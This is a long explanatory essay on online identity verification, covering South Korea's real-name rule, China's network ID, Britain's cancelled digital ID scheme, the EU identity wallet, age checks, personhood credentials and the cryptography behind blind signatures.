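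On a well-known community portal, the effect was less consistent. *An Empirical Study of the Internet Bulletin Board Real-Name System* (Woo, Nah and Choi, 2010) found that abuse fell in replies to abusive posts, but not in other replies or in original posts. The checks seem to have calmed quarrels without deterring the people who started them. Fewer people took part, and those who did wrote less and deleted more of what they had written. Some of the deleted posts may have been abusive, and some may have been criticism that the writer no longer felt safe leaving up.

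A third dataset suggests the opposite. By the general election of April 2012, the regulator had announced it would drop the rule, and some news sites had already stopped checking. Cho and Kwon's *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (2015) covers 13,219 political comments from 26 news sites during the two-week campaign. On the five sites that still verified commenters, 18.1 percent of comments contained swearing or name-calling, compared with 11.5 percent on the other 21.

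Cho and Kwon conclude that the rule was associated with more abuse. I wouldn't put much weight on that, because five sites is a very small sample, each site had its own readers, and 71 people wrote almost half of the comments. Among people who left no more than three comments, the gap shrank to 15.4 against 12.6 percent. But if identity checks made commenters much more civil, the effect should be visible somewhere in these figures, and it isn't.

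People posting these comments could log in through a social media account, which showed their profile next to the comment. Of the comments posted this way, 10.7 percent were abusive, compared with 17.0 percent of the rest. Polite people may be more willing to link their accounts. It is also plausible that commenters care more about what their friends will see than about what a website could tell the police.

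### Thirty-five million records

In July 2011 hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. Together the two sites had about 35 million users, in a country of around 50 million people. The Korea Times reported at the time that the hackers took names, usernames, email addresses and phone numbers, along with resident registration numbers and passwords in encoded form. Most people keep the same registration number for life, so they can't simply change it after a theft as they would a password.

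Inside Privacy's *South Korea Plans to End Requirements for Internet Users*, a post on a law firm's blog, argues that the real-name rule made the breach worse. That is only partly fair, because the rule didn't cover social networks and large sites were collecting registration numbers before it existed. The hackers would probably have found plenty of personal data without it. But the rule did make a bad practice mandatory by requiring sites to store identity details for as long as a comment stayed online.

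The government soon confirmed that it planned to scrap the rule, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea* (2011), but the Constitutional Court of Korea acted first. Three people had gone to court after being blocked from commenting on YouTube's Korean site and two news sites without verifying their identities. Media Today, an online newspaper that had to begin checks in 2010, also went to court. On 23 August 2012, the court unanimously struck the rule down in *2010 Heon Ma 47, 252 (consolidated)*.

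The judges accepted that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim and that verification was a reasonable way to pursue it, but they objected that it was unnecessary. Police can trace a poster through an internet address, sites can remove or block a post, and victims can sue. A poster might avoid being traced by using a stranger's computer, but might also get around verification by entering a stranger's registration number.

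They also thought the rule was too broad. As written, it applied even to people who only read a site, though the regulator enforced it only against those who posted. It covered sites based on estimates of their daily users that nobody could make accurately. And it required storing everyone's details to catch a few, treating citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers".

The judges found little benefit to weigh against these costs. The regulator's own research had found no significant fall in abusive posts. Korean users could move to foreign sites, so the law burdened Korean companies while the abuse moved elsewhere. The judges also thought that people unsure what the law prohibited would say nothing, and that anonymity mattered most to people without power who wanted to criticise the majority.

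The judges relied partly on the fact that almost no other country had such a rule, which made it both suspicious and easy to dodge. That argument has been getting weaker as more countries adopt identity checks. The evidence that South Korea's checks hardly worked doesn't depend on what other countries do.

Proposals for real-name rules kept coming back. In 2019 the regulator's chairman promised to support a new bill, again because of malicious comments, according to ETNews. A 2021 bill would have made sites display users' IDs. Opponents said this would in effect restore the old rule, because a site can't display an ID without first collecting one, as Asia Economy's *Can We Reduce 'Akple'?* reported. The court did allow some identity checks. In 2022 it upheld them, by five votes to four, for message boards run by public institutions, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional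 Validity of Real-Name System*.

South Korea's newest law on false information relies on penalties after publication rather than real-name rules. Since 7 July 2026, YouTubers with more than 100,000 subscribers and busy TikTok accounts have faced punitive damages if they show content that the authorities define as unlawful (Jung Min-ho, 2026, *Korea's 'fake news' law set to redraw online speech rules*). Critics fear censorship. Still, despite its long history of real-name rules and its worry about falsehoods online, South Korea chose an approach much closer to the remedies the judges had preferred.

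### China: the phone number as a name tag

China's rules expanded in the same years and were not struck down. *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), by the human rights groups CHRD and ARTICLE 19, traces their growth from 2009, when city governments began requiring message boards, chat services, microblogs and online games to collect real names. This became national policy in 2012, and in 2013 the government extended identity registration to phone users. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 required internet services across the country to verify users' identities.

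A phone number therefore links an account to a named person. People show an identity card to get a number, then use the number to open an account. The police can trace a post back to the account, the number and the card. China's labelling measures allow a mark on an AI-made picture to lead to a person in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that the rule improved what people posted. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares the country's two most popular platforms for investors, which introduced verification at different times. Information quality rose on the platform that verified its users, relative to the other, which benefits anyone who buys shares on a stranger's advice. But false claims about investments cost readers money, so the finding may not apply to other subjects. The comparison also can't measure the value of posts that people decided not to write.

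### The network number

Since 15 July 2025, China has offered another way to satisfy its real-name rules. The Ministry of Public Security's *Measures for the National Network Identity Authentication Public Service* (2025) set up a central platform that confirms people's identities to apps and websites.

1. A user downloads the state's app, presents an identity document and has her face scanned.
2. The platform gives her a *network number*, which the Qingdao Morning Post (2025) describes as ten random letters and digits, and a *network certificate*, a digital credential that carries the number and her identity details in unreadable form.
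3. When an app has to verify who she is, she chooses this option, and the app asks the state platform to confirm her identity.
4. The app normally receives only the result. It may not ask her for her name or card number as well, unless another law requires it or she agrees.

The Yangcheng Evening News's *What are network numbers and network certificates?* (2026) draws on social media posts by the police and state television. It quotes a Tsinghua University professor as saying that each confirmation works only once, so a thief gains nothing by copying it. Parents must apply for children under 14. The platform can also tell an app that a user is a minor or elderly, to help the app meet its legal duties to them.

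| | Phone number or identity card given to each app | Network number |
|---|---|---|
| What the app learns | Details that identify the person | That the check succeeded, unless a law requires more |
| What hackers could steal from the app | Those details, for every customer | Much less, if the app kept nothing else |
| What the state can see | Records it requests from companies and phone operators | Identity details of everyone enrolled; it could also log which app asked, and when |
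| How the state could shut someone out | Have each company close her account | Withdraw one certificate, if apps accept nothing else |

The official case rests mostly on the second row. A Chinese identity number reveals its owner's home region, birth date and sex. The Qingdao paper describes online groups that publish opponents' private details, known as "opening the box", and companies that hold a great deal of personal data but spend too little on protecting it. In the SK Communications breach, hackers took millions of registration numbers from Nate and Cyworld, which they could not have done if the sites had held only a confirmation for each user.

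Officials sum this up as having a real name without showing it, according to Hangzhou Online's *One year of the network identity measures* (2026), which reprints a police account. They also want to catch online accounts registered in one person's name and used by another. Guangming Online's *40 million people have applied for the national network ID* (2026) adds three more problems: ticket touts at the National Museum, people who sit exams for others, and fraudsters who use leaked flight bookings to offer fake refunds. These problems all predate generative AI, and neither article mentions deepfakes.

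### One place to be tracked or cut off

CHRD and ARTICLE 19 were responding to a July 2024 draft, but most of their objections also apply to the final text. Personal data would move from many companies into one government system, which holds each applicant's card number and photograph. Confirming a login doesn't reveal what someone then reads or writes, so their argument that users would give the state access to their "entire digital trail" goes too far. But a list of the apps a person uses and when she verified herself in each would still be valuable to an investigator, because it could connect an account in her own name with one she thought was separate.

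The measures do limit the state's platform, which may collect only the data it needs for checks and may not use it for anything else without consent. Other laws can create exceptions to both limits, and the platform need not tell people how it uses their data where the law requires secrecy. The police ministry developed the app and shares responsibility for punishing breaches, so a person who suspected the ministry of misusing her data would have to complain to the ministry itself.

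These are promises about conduct. The measures don't require cryptography that would keep the platform from seeing where people use their certificates. Adler and colleagues' proposal for personhood credentials includes such cryptography.

The newer danger is exclusion. A person whom Weibo bans today can still open another app. If apps came to accept only the network certificate, a person whose certificate was withdrawn would lose access to all of them at once. The critics compare this with the health codes of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the status shown on a phone could decide whether someone was allowed to travel. After a Tsinghua law professor publicly drew the same comparison, Weibo suspended her account and blocked searches for phrases such as "national Internet ID". That episode makes it harder to trust that officials would use the system with restraint.

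For now the certificate can't be used this way against most people, because they don't have one. The measures make the service voluntary. Government departments must keep other ways of proving identity, and platforms must treat people who use them the same as those who use the certificate. But users must still identify themselves, and can choose only which organisation checks their identity.

After a year, 40 million people had enrolled, Guangming Online reports. That is about 3.6 percent of China's internet users at the end of 2025, based on the total in Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). Those enrolled had used the service 280 million times, an average of seven times each. More than 530 apps and websites accept it, including WeChat, Weibo, Taobao and Douyin, and so do the six largest state banks. Most people haven't enrolled even though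 the service is so widely accepted, which doesn't look like strong public demand for proof of identity.

Even if the service never becomes compulsory, people could feel pressure to use it because living without it becomes tiresome. The police count 25 laws, regulations and policy documents that now mention the service, and eight from the past year either mention it or encourage organisations to give it priority. Registration for civil service exams is gradually moving to it. The Tsinghua professor in the Yangcheng Evening News expects it to work eventually wherever people now show a card, including hotels, trains and cash withdrawals.

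### The reasons governments give now

The newest proposals in the region still rest mainly on older concerns, such as fraud. Vietnam has checked the identities behind more than 93 million mobile subscriptions, and it matches new subscribers' faces as well as their names, according to Hai Phong News' *Over 93 million mobile subscribers complete identity verification process* (2026). The stated aims are to clean up records and reduce fraud. The rule covers phones, not social media, but China's experience shows how easily a verified phone number can be used to verify a social media account.

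Malaysia's state-backed digital identity had almost 10 million accounts in February 2026, and the company behind it wanted 17 million by the end of the year. Its deputy chief executive hoped wider use would reduce online fraud, according to The Star's *MyDigital ID targets 17 million registered accounts by end-2026* (2026). Some of that fraud will involve cloned voices and faces, so AI may strengthen the case for identity checks in both countries, even though officials argue for them on other grounds.

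South Korea has returned to the question of online identity checks, this time to protect children. In November 2026 its media regulator was considering a plan to bar under-14s from opening social media accounts, and to turn off personalised recommendations and endless scrolling by default for users aged 14 to 19. Jung Da-hyun (2026), in *Gov't weighs tighter social media restrictions for minors, targeting addictive features*, reports that platforms would have to verify users' ages. The regulator is concerned about addictive design and hopes to settle the details by mid-2027.

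An age check need not record a name, but a platform must learn something about its adult users to identify the thirteen-year-olds. Social networks, which the 2007 rule did not cover, would be the first platforms required to check ages.

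## National digital identity: Britain's cancelled scheme and the EU wallet

Age checks and real-name rules are easier to run where people already have a state-issued digital ID. The British government announced plans for one in September 2025, and a new prime minister cancelled them ten months later. EU countries must offer their residents one by the end of 2026.

A *digital identity* is an electronic record of facts about a person, such as her name and age, that she can use to prove those facts. Many people in Britain already hold at least one, often from a private company, according to *Managing digital identity* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The dispute was about a digital identity that the government would issue and employers would have to check.

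### Ten months in Britain

Britain abolished identity cards after the Second World War, and people there usually prove who they are with a passport or driving licence (Bruce, 2026, *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme*). Tony Blair's government tried to bring cards back, but a later government cancelled them in 2010 on civil liberties grounds, after officials had issued fewer than 15,000, Law Gazette reported. By 2019, Verify, a login for public services that relied on private companies, had missed all its original performance targets, according to UK Parliament's *Digital ID*.

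Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced the new scheme, due to launch by 2029. In a speech quoted in Global Government Forum's *MPs urge UK government to rebuild trust following digital ID launch ‘fiasco’*, he said people without a digital ID "will not be able to work in the United Kingdom". Employers would have to check the ID before hiring anyone, which he hoped would discourage illegal migration. Bruce reports that Starmer also wanted to counter Reform UK, the right-wing party then leading the polls.

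Dunlop and Rutter (2026), in *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, write that officials developed the plan in secret, that Labour's manifesto did not mention it, and that the government's spending plans did not fund it. Their most damaging point is about the scheme's main purpose, checking that new staff may work in Britain. Employers are already supposed to do this, and the government never explained why those who ignore the paper documents would check a digital one.

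In August 2025, before the announcement, Ipsos found that 57 percent of respondents supported a national ID card scheme, although many worried about data security and how the government would run it, according to Bangor University. After the announcement, 2,984,193 people signed a petition against digital ID on Parliament's website, almost thirty times the number needed for MPs to consider a debate. The Home Affairs Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, received about 3,500 statements from the public, most of them hostile.

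People who sign petitions and write to committees are not a representative sample, so these numbers don't measure how far support fell. But the committee's chair, Karen Bradley, said the public had generally liked the idea until the government's badly explained plans "spooked" them, according to GB News' *Keir Starmer handed blueprints for how to enforce digital ID*.

In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's finances, estimated that digital ID would cost around £1.8 billion over three financial years. In January 2026 ministers dropped the compulsory element and said digital ID would be one of several ways to prove a right to work. On 19 January a Conservative peer, Baroness Finn, called this "yet another U-turn" and asked whether the £1.8 billion estimate still stood, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 2026).

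Computer Weekly reported that ministers also changed the scheme's purpose from reducing illegal migration to making public services easier to use. The UK government consulted the public in March and asked what information a digital ID should hold to end "the rummage for a utility bill or bank statement".

*Mandatory to manageable* (2026), published by the Home Affairs Committee in May, criticises the government for rushing the policy and questions whether it could deliver the scheme. Bradley called the original plans "nothing short of a fiasco". The committee did not, however, ask ministers to abandon digital ID, according to Mobile ID World's *UK Digital ID Plan Faces Trust Test After Committee Report*.

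Andy Burnham abandoned the digital ID scheme. The day after Labour elected him leader in July, his spokesperson said he would scrap it on taking office and spend the time and money on priorities such as the cost of living. Dunlop and Rutter point out that the scheme had no funding to redirect. About 60 people were working on it, and technical work had not begun. Burnham knew the subject well because his first junior ministerial job, in the 2000s, had included responsibility for Blair's identity cards.

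### The reasons ministers gave

UK Parliament's *Do not introduce Digital ID cards* (2025) includes the government's answer to the petition, dated 2 October 2025. Ministers gave three main reasons for digital ID: to tackle illegal migration, to make government services easier to reach, and to save money. They also mentioned modern slavery and the one in ten British adults who have no physical photo ID, but not AI or deepfakes.

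Ministers came closest to citing AI when they said they wanted to crack down on forged documents and argued that digitally checkable credentials are safer than papers, which people can lose, copy or forge. AI does make convincing forgeries cheaper, as American officials had already warned banks. But ministers left AI out in October 2025, when they were trying to calm nearly three million people and it would have been an easy reason to add. This case counts against the expectation that distrust of AI drives identity schemes.

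The Bangor University article argues that ministers should have said more about fraud, and puts identity theft at £1.8 billion a year. The scheme would have cost £1.8 billion over three years, or about £600 million a year, so it would have needed to prevent about a third of all identity theft to cover its costs in those years from that saving alone. That is a demanding target, although a working system would presumably cost less to run than to build.

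Ministers also told the petitioners that nobody would have to get a digital ID, but that it would be "mandatory for some applications". Employers would have had to check it, so anyone starting a new job would have needed one, though people who weren't looking for work, such as pensioners, could have gone without. Of the cases so far outside China and South Korea, this plan came closest to a compulsory identity check for a whole population, and ministers justified it on the grounds of immigration.

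### What outlived the scheme

Cancelling the government's ID did not end identity checks. The committee noted in May that ministers still planned to make digital right-to-work checks mandatory, though they no longer required a government ID for them. Dunlop and Rutter expected this to continue under Burnham, with private companies doing the checks.

The National Audit Office counts 275 companies that carry out right-to-work, right-to-rent and similar checks under government standards. Burt (2026) reports in *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* that certified private verification was close to becoming mandatory by September 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is also working to support the use of certified checks against money laundering and as proof of age for buying alcohol.

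The government's own tools, GOV.UK One Login and GOV.UK Wallet, also survive. One Login gives people a single account for public services, and the wallet will hold official documents such as a digital driving licence. The government plans for its agencies to put digital copies of their documents in the wallet by 2027. The originals will stay there, and private verifiers will get only *derived* credentials, which they create from those originals (Burt (2026), in *UK guidance indicates only gov’t digital ID wallet will get primary credentials*).

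The result is less tidy than the cancelled scheme. For example, the National Audit Office notes that polling stations still do not accept a certified private digital identity. The change may help privacy by spreading a person's checks among several companies, so that no single one need hold them all, but the person also has to trust companies that their employer or landlord chose.

Britain may also move closer to the EU. After a summit in Brussels on 20 November, both sides said in the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) that they had agreed "a series of deliverables" to deepen their cooperation. Three days later, Shepherd's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (2026) reported plans for closer work on cybersecurity, AI and other areas. The National Audit Office thinks the EU's digital wallets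 are likely to influence British policy anyway, because Britain will have to decide early whether its own system should work with them.

### From the state to the phone

The European Commission proposed a digital identity wallet in June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, amended an older law on electronic identification and requires each EU country to offer its residents a free *European Digital Identity Wallet*. The Commission argues that the wallet will improve online security, simplify checks and make online services safer, according to The European's *Is Europe sleepwalking into identity-linked internet access?*.

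The wallet is an app that the European Commission says can hold driving licences, prescriptions and educational qualifications, and can prove a single fact about its owner, such as her age, without revealing her identity. *Digital Identity Wallets* (2025), by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), compares it to a leather wallet. People's credentials are now scattered across platforms that mostly control them, and the wallet should let people manage them in one place.

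Suppose a woman wants to rent a car.

1. Her government puts *person identification data*, or PID, into her wallet. This is a signed set of facts that identifies her, and EU rules require each person's set to be unique within the country.
2. The rental company must already have registered as a service that may ask for wallet data. It proves this to her wallet with a certificate before it receives anything.
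3. She sees the request and decides whether to share the facts.
4. Her wallet sends the facts she approved, the government's signature, and a proof that her phone holds the secret key that belongs to the credential.
5. The company checks the signature with the government's public key. As with a mobile driver's licence, a copy is useless without the phone's secret key.

The registration rules apply from 24 December 2026, according to Porcelli. They should make it harder for anonymous scam sites to collect identities, and they help regulators pursue companies that ask for too much information. A hobbyist who runs a small forum would also have to register before asking visitors for anything from their wallets.

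Selective disclosure (showing one fact and hiding the rest) depends on the way the government signs her data. Let *m₁, …, mₙ* be the facts, one of which is "over 18: yes". For each fact the government picks a random number *rᵢ* and computes the hash *hᵢ = H(rᵢ, mᵢ)*. It then signs the list of hashes together with her phone's public key *pk*:

*S = Sign(h₁, …, hₙ, pk)*

Her phone proves her age by sending the "over 18" fact, its random number, the whole list of hashes, *pk* and *S*. The service recomputes the hash of that fact, finds it in the list and checks the signature. It can't read the other facts from their hashes. Without the random numbers, a service could find her birth date by hashing every possible date and seeing which one matched, because a century has only about 36,500 of them.

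A service can also ask for none of the facts, in which case it learns only that somebody holds a valid PID. (Some researchers want to use this to issue anonymous tokens that prove a person is present.)

### A signature that works like a serial number

The woman can still be identified when she hides facts on her credential, because the hashes, *pk* and *S* are the same every time she uses it. Suppose she shows her bank her name, and later shows a forum for problem gamblers only that she is over 18. Both store *S*. If hackers steal both databases, or police obtain them, they can search for the matching *S* and link her name to her forum account.

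Governments can reduce this problem by issuing many single-use copies of a credential, each with its own random numbers and signature. The bank and the forum would then hold different signatures. But the government could recognise every copy it issued, so it could still identify her if the forum handed over its records. The single-use keys on Google's Pixel phones have a similar weakness.

A zero-knowledge proof would close that gap. Her phone would prove that it holds a valid government signature on an "over 18" credential, without showing the signature, the hashes or the public key. The proof would look different each time, so the forum would have nothing that the bank or the government could match.

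| How the wallet presents the credential | Can two services link her visits by comparing records? | Can the issuer trace her if a service shares its records? |
|---|---|---|
| Same credential every time | Yes | Yes |
| A fresh copy each time | No | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No |

The table covers only what the cryptography reveals. If the rental company and the bank both need her name, they can use it to match her whichever method the wallet uses, and a website still sees her network address unless she hides it. Zero-knowledge proofs also make a stolen credential harder to cancel, because services can't look up a hidden serial number. Paquin's private photo signatures would have the same problem.

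Porcelli, whose paper was last revised on 31 October 2026, writes that a reusable zero-knowledge proof of holding a PID exists in theory but that nobody can deploy it yet. The wallets governments release this winter will therefore probably start with one of the first two methods. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reported in September that digital rights groups thought the safeguards were not ready and feared the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

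### The end-of-2026 deadline

Each EU government must offer a wallet by the end of December, but residents need not install it, so a country could meet its legal duty with an app that hardly anyone uses.

Governments start from very different positions. According to the National Audit Office, Swedes already use digital identities from private companies, especially banks, while in Denmark the government sets the standards and the banking sector provides the technology. Estonia has a state system that British ministers held up as an example, saying it reportedly saves each citizen hours every month. A Swede whose bank login works everywhere may see little reason to switch to the EU wallet, but it could help much more in countries where people still queue with paper documents.

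The National Audit Office, drawing on evidence from several countries, concludes that in places without a history of compulsory identity systems, digital identity succeeds when people find it useful. It lists the main attractions as convenience, time saved and being able to reuse one identity in many places, and the obstacles as concerns about privacy and security. If that is right, the wallet's success will depend more on how many useful services accept it than on whether governments meet the December date. Banks will have to accept it by late 2027, which should help.

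### Proving an age with disposable tickets

One of the wallet's first major uses will probably be age checks. The Commission has designed an age-verification app to go with the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, and in April 2026 it urged member states to make the app available by the end of the year. The checks are meant to keep children away from unsuitable parts of the internet, which has no obvious connection to distrust of AI-made media.

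The app uses the second method in the table. A dedicated provider checks a person's age once, then sends her phone a batch of signed statements, called *attestations*, showing only that she is over the age limit. The app gives a different one to each site that asks. The site checks the signature against a list of trusted providers. It doesn't have to register, unlike a company that asks for a PID.

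Suppose a 30-year-old gets a batch of 30 attestations and uses one at a gambling site and another at a pornography site. Neither site learns her name, and the sites can't tell that they had the same visitor. The provider doesn't see where she uses the attestations, but if it kept a record of those it issued and either site gave it the one it had received, the provider could look up which customer had it. Porcelli also cites research showing that a malicious issuer can trace users through the values it signs in a batch.

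Her anonymity therefore depends on the provider not keeping such a record, or on the sites not sharing theirs. A court order could overcome either protection unless the records no longer existed. Even without the sites' records, the provider can estimate how often she passes age checks, because the app has to return for more attestations when a batch runs out. Someone who needs 30 new attestations after ten days has been passing about three age checks a day.

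Zero-knowledge proofs, the specification's preferred method, would remove the first problem and most of the second. Each proof would look new to the site, so the app could reuse the same credential while it stayed valid, and people would collect new batches less often.

Neither method shows who is holding the phone. An older brother could pass an age check on his phone and hand it to a 14-year-old, just as he could buy cigarettes for him. A site could prevent this by demanding a fresh face scan each time, but that would collect far more data than the app was designed to reveal.

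The app still compares well with the checks some Americans face. In US states that require age checks, one company serves over 60 percent of the sites that verify visitors. Porcelli reports that it often requires visitors to provide a photograph of their face, a government ID and the site they are trying to visit, and that this information may reach other companies. The EU's provider needs to know a visitor's age but not which site they want to visit, which is a large improvement even if the provider is careless with its records.

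### More uses over time

Privacy campaigners worry about *function creep*, the tendency of a system built for one purpose to acquire others. The British scheme gained new purposes before it was built. The October reply to the petition opened with illegal migration, but it also covered tax records, benefits, buying alcohol and, "over time", a range of private services. By January the main purpose had changed. Ministers said they would consult on whether to include people from the age of 13, although 13-year-olds are too young for most of the jobs the scheme was meant to police.

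Each new use may be reasonable, and a credential that serves only one purpose would be poor value. But the National Audit Office objects that each added purpose makes a system more complex to design and deliver. The privacy objection is that people agree to the first use and can't easily withdraw when more are added.

The EU's regulation openly sets out many uses for the wallet, so they should surprise no one. Pressure to verify everyone is more likely to come from the age app, because sites that use it don't have to register. This spares small websites paperwork, but it leaves no official list of which sites check ages, and it removes a step that might have discouraged sites with no real need to check. If sites can ask without registering, more of them will, and people could get used to proving something about themselves before they read a page. Selective disclosure wouldn't reduce the number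 of sites that ask, because it limits only what each site learns.

### People without a phone or a passport

Ministers presented digital ID as a way to include the one in ten adults without photo ID, but those adults would also find it hardest to get. The National Audit Office says that creating a digital identity typically involves using a phone to read the chip in a passport and record a short video, which someone with no passport and an old phone can't do. The civil liberties group Liberty argued that the most marginalised people were unlikely to be able to get a digital ID, so a compulsory one would shut them out of work.

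In the March consultation, the government promised help for people who struggle with technology or have no other ID. Dunlop and Rutter thought such help was important but would have been expensive. The promise is hard to assess because nobody had settled what the scheme would cost. Dropping compulsion in January did more for these people than such help could, because they could again prove their right to work in other ways.

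Campaigners wanted that choice written into law. Big Brother Watch (2026), a British privacy group, told the government that without a legal right to use non-digital identification, a voluntary scheme could become mandatory "by stealth". This could happen if shops or landlords stopped accepting paper documents. The EU's regulation comes close to providing this right. It makes the wallet voluntary and requires that people who don't use it are not worse off when they look for work or use public and private services.

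The EU's guarantee of equal treatment for people without the wallet is stronger than anything ministers offered in Britain, but somebody has to enforce it. A bank could keep one branch an hour's drive away open for these customers and claim to offer an alternative. China's voluntary network certificate comes with a similar guarantee, but some official procedures are moving to it anyway.

### What the state could see

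Big Brother Watch demanded that a digital ID never "phone home" (contact the government each time someone uses it), leave an audit trail, or use a single identifying number for each person.

The EU wallet can meet the first demand, because a service needs only the government's public key to check a signature. With China's network number, by contrast, a state platform confirms each check and could record it. But if a service using the EU wallet asked the issuer whether a particular credential had been cancelled, it would still reveal the credential's use. Signed photographs have the same problem, and the solution Golaszewski and colleagues proposed for them, a published list of cancellations, would also work here.

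Banning audit trails would prevent citizens from seeing when someone has accessed their data, a feature the Bangor University article praises in Estonia's system. A government could log what officials look up without logging where citizens show their ID, but it would have to build the two functions separately and keep them apart.

A single number for each person would make it easy to combine records from different departments. The National Audit Office reports that India's Aadhaar system, which uses such a number, had security and privacy problems at first but later became more secure. Some countries use a different number for each sector. A government might compute a person's tax number as *H(k, person, "tax")* and her health number as *H(k, person, "health")*, where *k* is a secret key. Someone who steals both databases can't match the two numbers, but whoever holds *k* can.

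The PID doesn't have to contain a universal number, but it must be unique to each person, so any service that receives all of it can recognise that person. Preventing this depends largely on services asking for less of the data.

Inconsistent government records accidentally give people in Britain some protection from surveillance. The National Audit Office explains that after a person logs in, officials still have to match her to the right record in each system, and old systems may represent the same person in different ways. This makes it hard to deliver the joined-up services that ministers wanted, and also to assemble a complete file on one person. If a future government cleans up the records to improve services, it will also remove this obstacle to surveillance.

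### Cancelling a person's identity

The most serious power in any state identity system is the power to withdraw an identity. Under Starmer's first plan, someone whose digital ID stopped working, whether by mistake or by an official's decision, could not have started a new job until somebody fixed it. Ministers told the petitioners that going without a digital ID would not be a crime and that police could not demand to see one during a stop and search, but they did not explain what would happen to someone whose ID stopped working. The National Audit Office says governments that expand digital identity need to explain how people can seek redress.

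Supporters could fairly reply that governments can already cancel a passport or driving licence, and that a digital ID is easier to replace than a lost document. But a bar may accept a cancelled paper licence for years because the barman has no way to check it, whereas a cancelled digital credential can stop working everywhere on the same day. That is useful when a credential has been stolen, but frightening for someone whose credential was cancelled by mistake.

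The EU wallet carries the same risk, because a government issues the PID and can withdraw it. The right to use other methods of identification matters most here. Losing the wallet is an inconvenience if a bank, an employer and a railway all still accept a passport, but it could cut someone off from all three at once if they have stopped.

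## Proving you are a person without saying who

Unlike a bank, which needs its customer's name, a discussion forum usually needs to know only that a new account belongs to a person who doesn't already run fifty others. Google's phone check can't confirm this, because one person can own fifty phones. An identity check can, but it also gives the forum a name it doesn't need.

In August 2024 Adler and colleagues proposed *personhood credentials* as a way to answer only the forum's question. Each is a digital statement that the issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from that issuer. Governments or private organizations could issue them, with or without scanning people's bodies.

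### One credential, many pseudonyms

An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and the holder has a separate, untraceable pseudonym at each service. Holders must periodically renew the credential or prove themselves again, so that a stolen or sold one stops working.

To refuse someone a second account, a forum has to recognise that she owns the first. The usual way to do this without learning who she is uses a number called a *nullifier*. When a person enrols, her phone picks a secret number *s*, and the issuer signs a credential containing *s* without seeing it. When she joins a forum, the phone sends *N = H(s, forum)* with a zero-knowledge proof that it computed *N* from the secret in a validly signed credential. If she tries to open a second account, her phone can only produce the same *N*, so the forum can refuse. A dating site would receive *H(s, dating site)*, which looks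 unrelated to *N*. The issuer can't calculate either number because it doesn't know *s*.

If someone loses the phone that holds their credential, a replacement with a new secret gives them new pseudonyms everywhere. A person banned from a forum could therefore report their phone lost and rejoin. Adler and colleagues warn that if people can replace credentials too easily, issuers will struggle to limit each person to one.

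They also want several competing issuers. A single issuer would hold data on everyone and could set whatever terms it liked. But if people could get unlimited credentials, a bot owner could collect thousands. If a forum accepted five issuers and allowed one account per credential, a determined person could open five accounts, which would be a nuisance but far less harmful than thousands.

### An old fraud that AI makes cheaper

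Adler and colleagues argue for acting now because AI-run accounts are spreading. CAPTCHAs no longer reliably stop these accounts, and the researchers argue that the other defences have gaps too. Paid subscriptions burden poorer users and don't stop a scam that earns more than the fee. Anyone can collect phone numbers and email addresses in bulk. Software that detects AI-made content misses a network of fake accounts that only reposts what real people wrote.

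Fake crowds differ from fake pictures because the deception lies in the number of people who seem to agree, even though every post may be genuine. The problem is older than generative AI. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received nearly 18 million fake comments when it consulted the public on repealing its net neutrality rules. A limit of one comment per credential would have stopped most of them without asking for names.

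The proposal assumes that AI cannot pass as a person in the physical world or break advanced cryptography, as Adler and colleagues believed in 2024. The second assumption looks less safe as AI gets better at mathematics, so an issuer would need a way to replace its cryptographic algorithms.

Proponents of anonymous credentials that prove someone is a person acknowledge several risks. People without a credential may find that others discount what they write. A hostile government could silence dissidents by refusing to give them one. Someone who broke a forum's rules by accident could not start again under a new name, as people can now. A dishonest site could pretend that a credential needed renewing and ask for a picture of a passport. An issuer could also secretly make credentials for people who don't exist, which a site could not detect from the proofs it received.

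### Signing a message without seeing it

A signer who saw the credential could recognise it later, so privacy depends on the signer not seeing what they sign. A *blind signature*, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented for electronic payments in the early 1980s, makes this possible. It is like signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the signature goes through to the letter inside.

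Small numbers are enough to show the method. The signer publishes *n* = 33 and *e* = 3, and keeps *d* = 7 secret. All results are remainders after division by 33. The signer chose these values so that raising a number to the power 3 and then to the power 7, or in the reverse order, gives back the original.

1. The holder wants a signature on the message 2. She picks a random *blinding factor*, 5, and computes 2 × 5³ = 250, which leaves 19. She sends 19.
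2. The signer raises 19 to the power 7, which leaves 13, and returns it.
3. She multiplies 13 by 20. This cancels the blinding factor, because 5 × 20 = 100, which leaves 1. The result is 260, which leaves 29.
4. Anyone can check the signature with the public numbers: 29³ = 24,389, which leaves 2.

The method works because the signer's secret power turns 5³ back into 5, and multiplying by 20 removes the 5. This leaves 2⁷, the same signature the signer would have produced by signing 2 openly.

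The signer saw only 19 and 13, and can't work out the message from them. If the holder had started with the message 7 and the blinding factor 4, she would also have sent 19, received 13, and ended up with 28, a valid signature on 7. Twenty different messages fit those two numbers equally well, so more computing power would not help the signer choose between them.

Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret, so real systems use values of *n* with more than 600 digits. They also scramble the message before signing it. Otherwise a forger could pick 29, cube it, and claim that the signer had approved the number 2.

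### Privacy Pass

*Privacy Pass*, the protocol behind Apple's tokens for websites, relies on blind signatures. Porcelli notes that its designers first wanted to spare Tor users from repeated puzzles.

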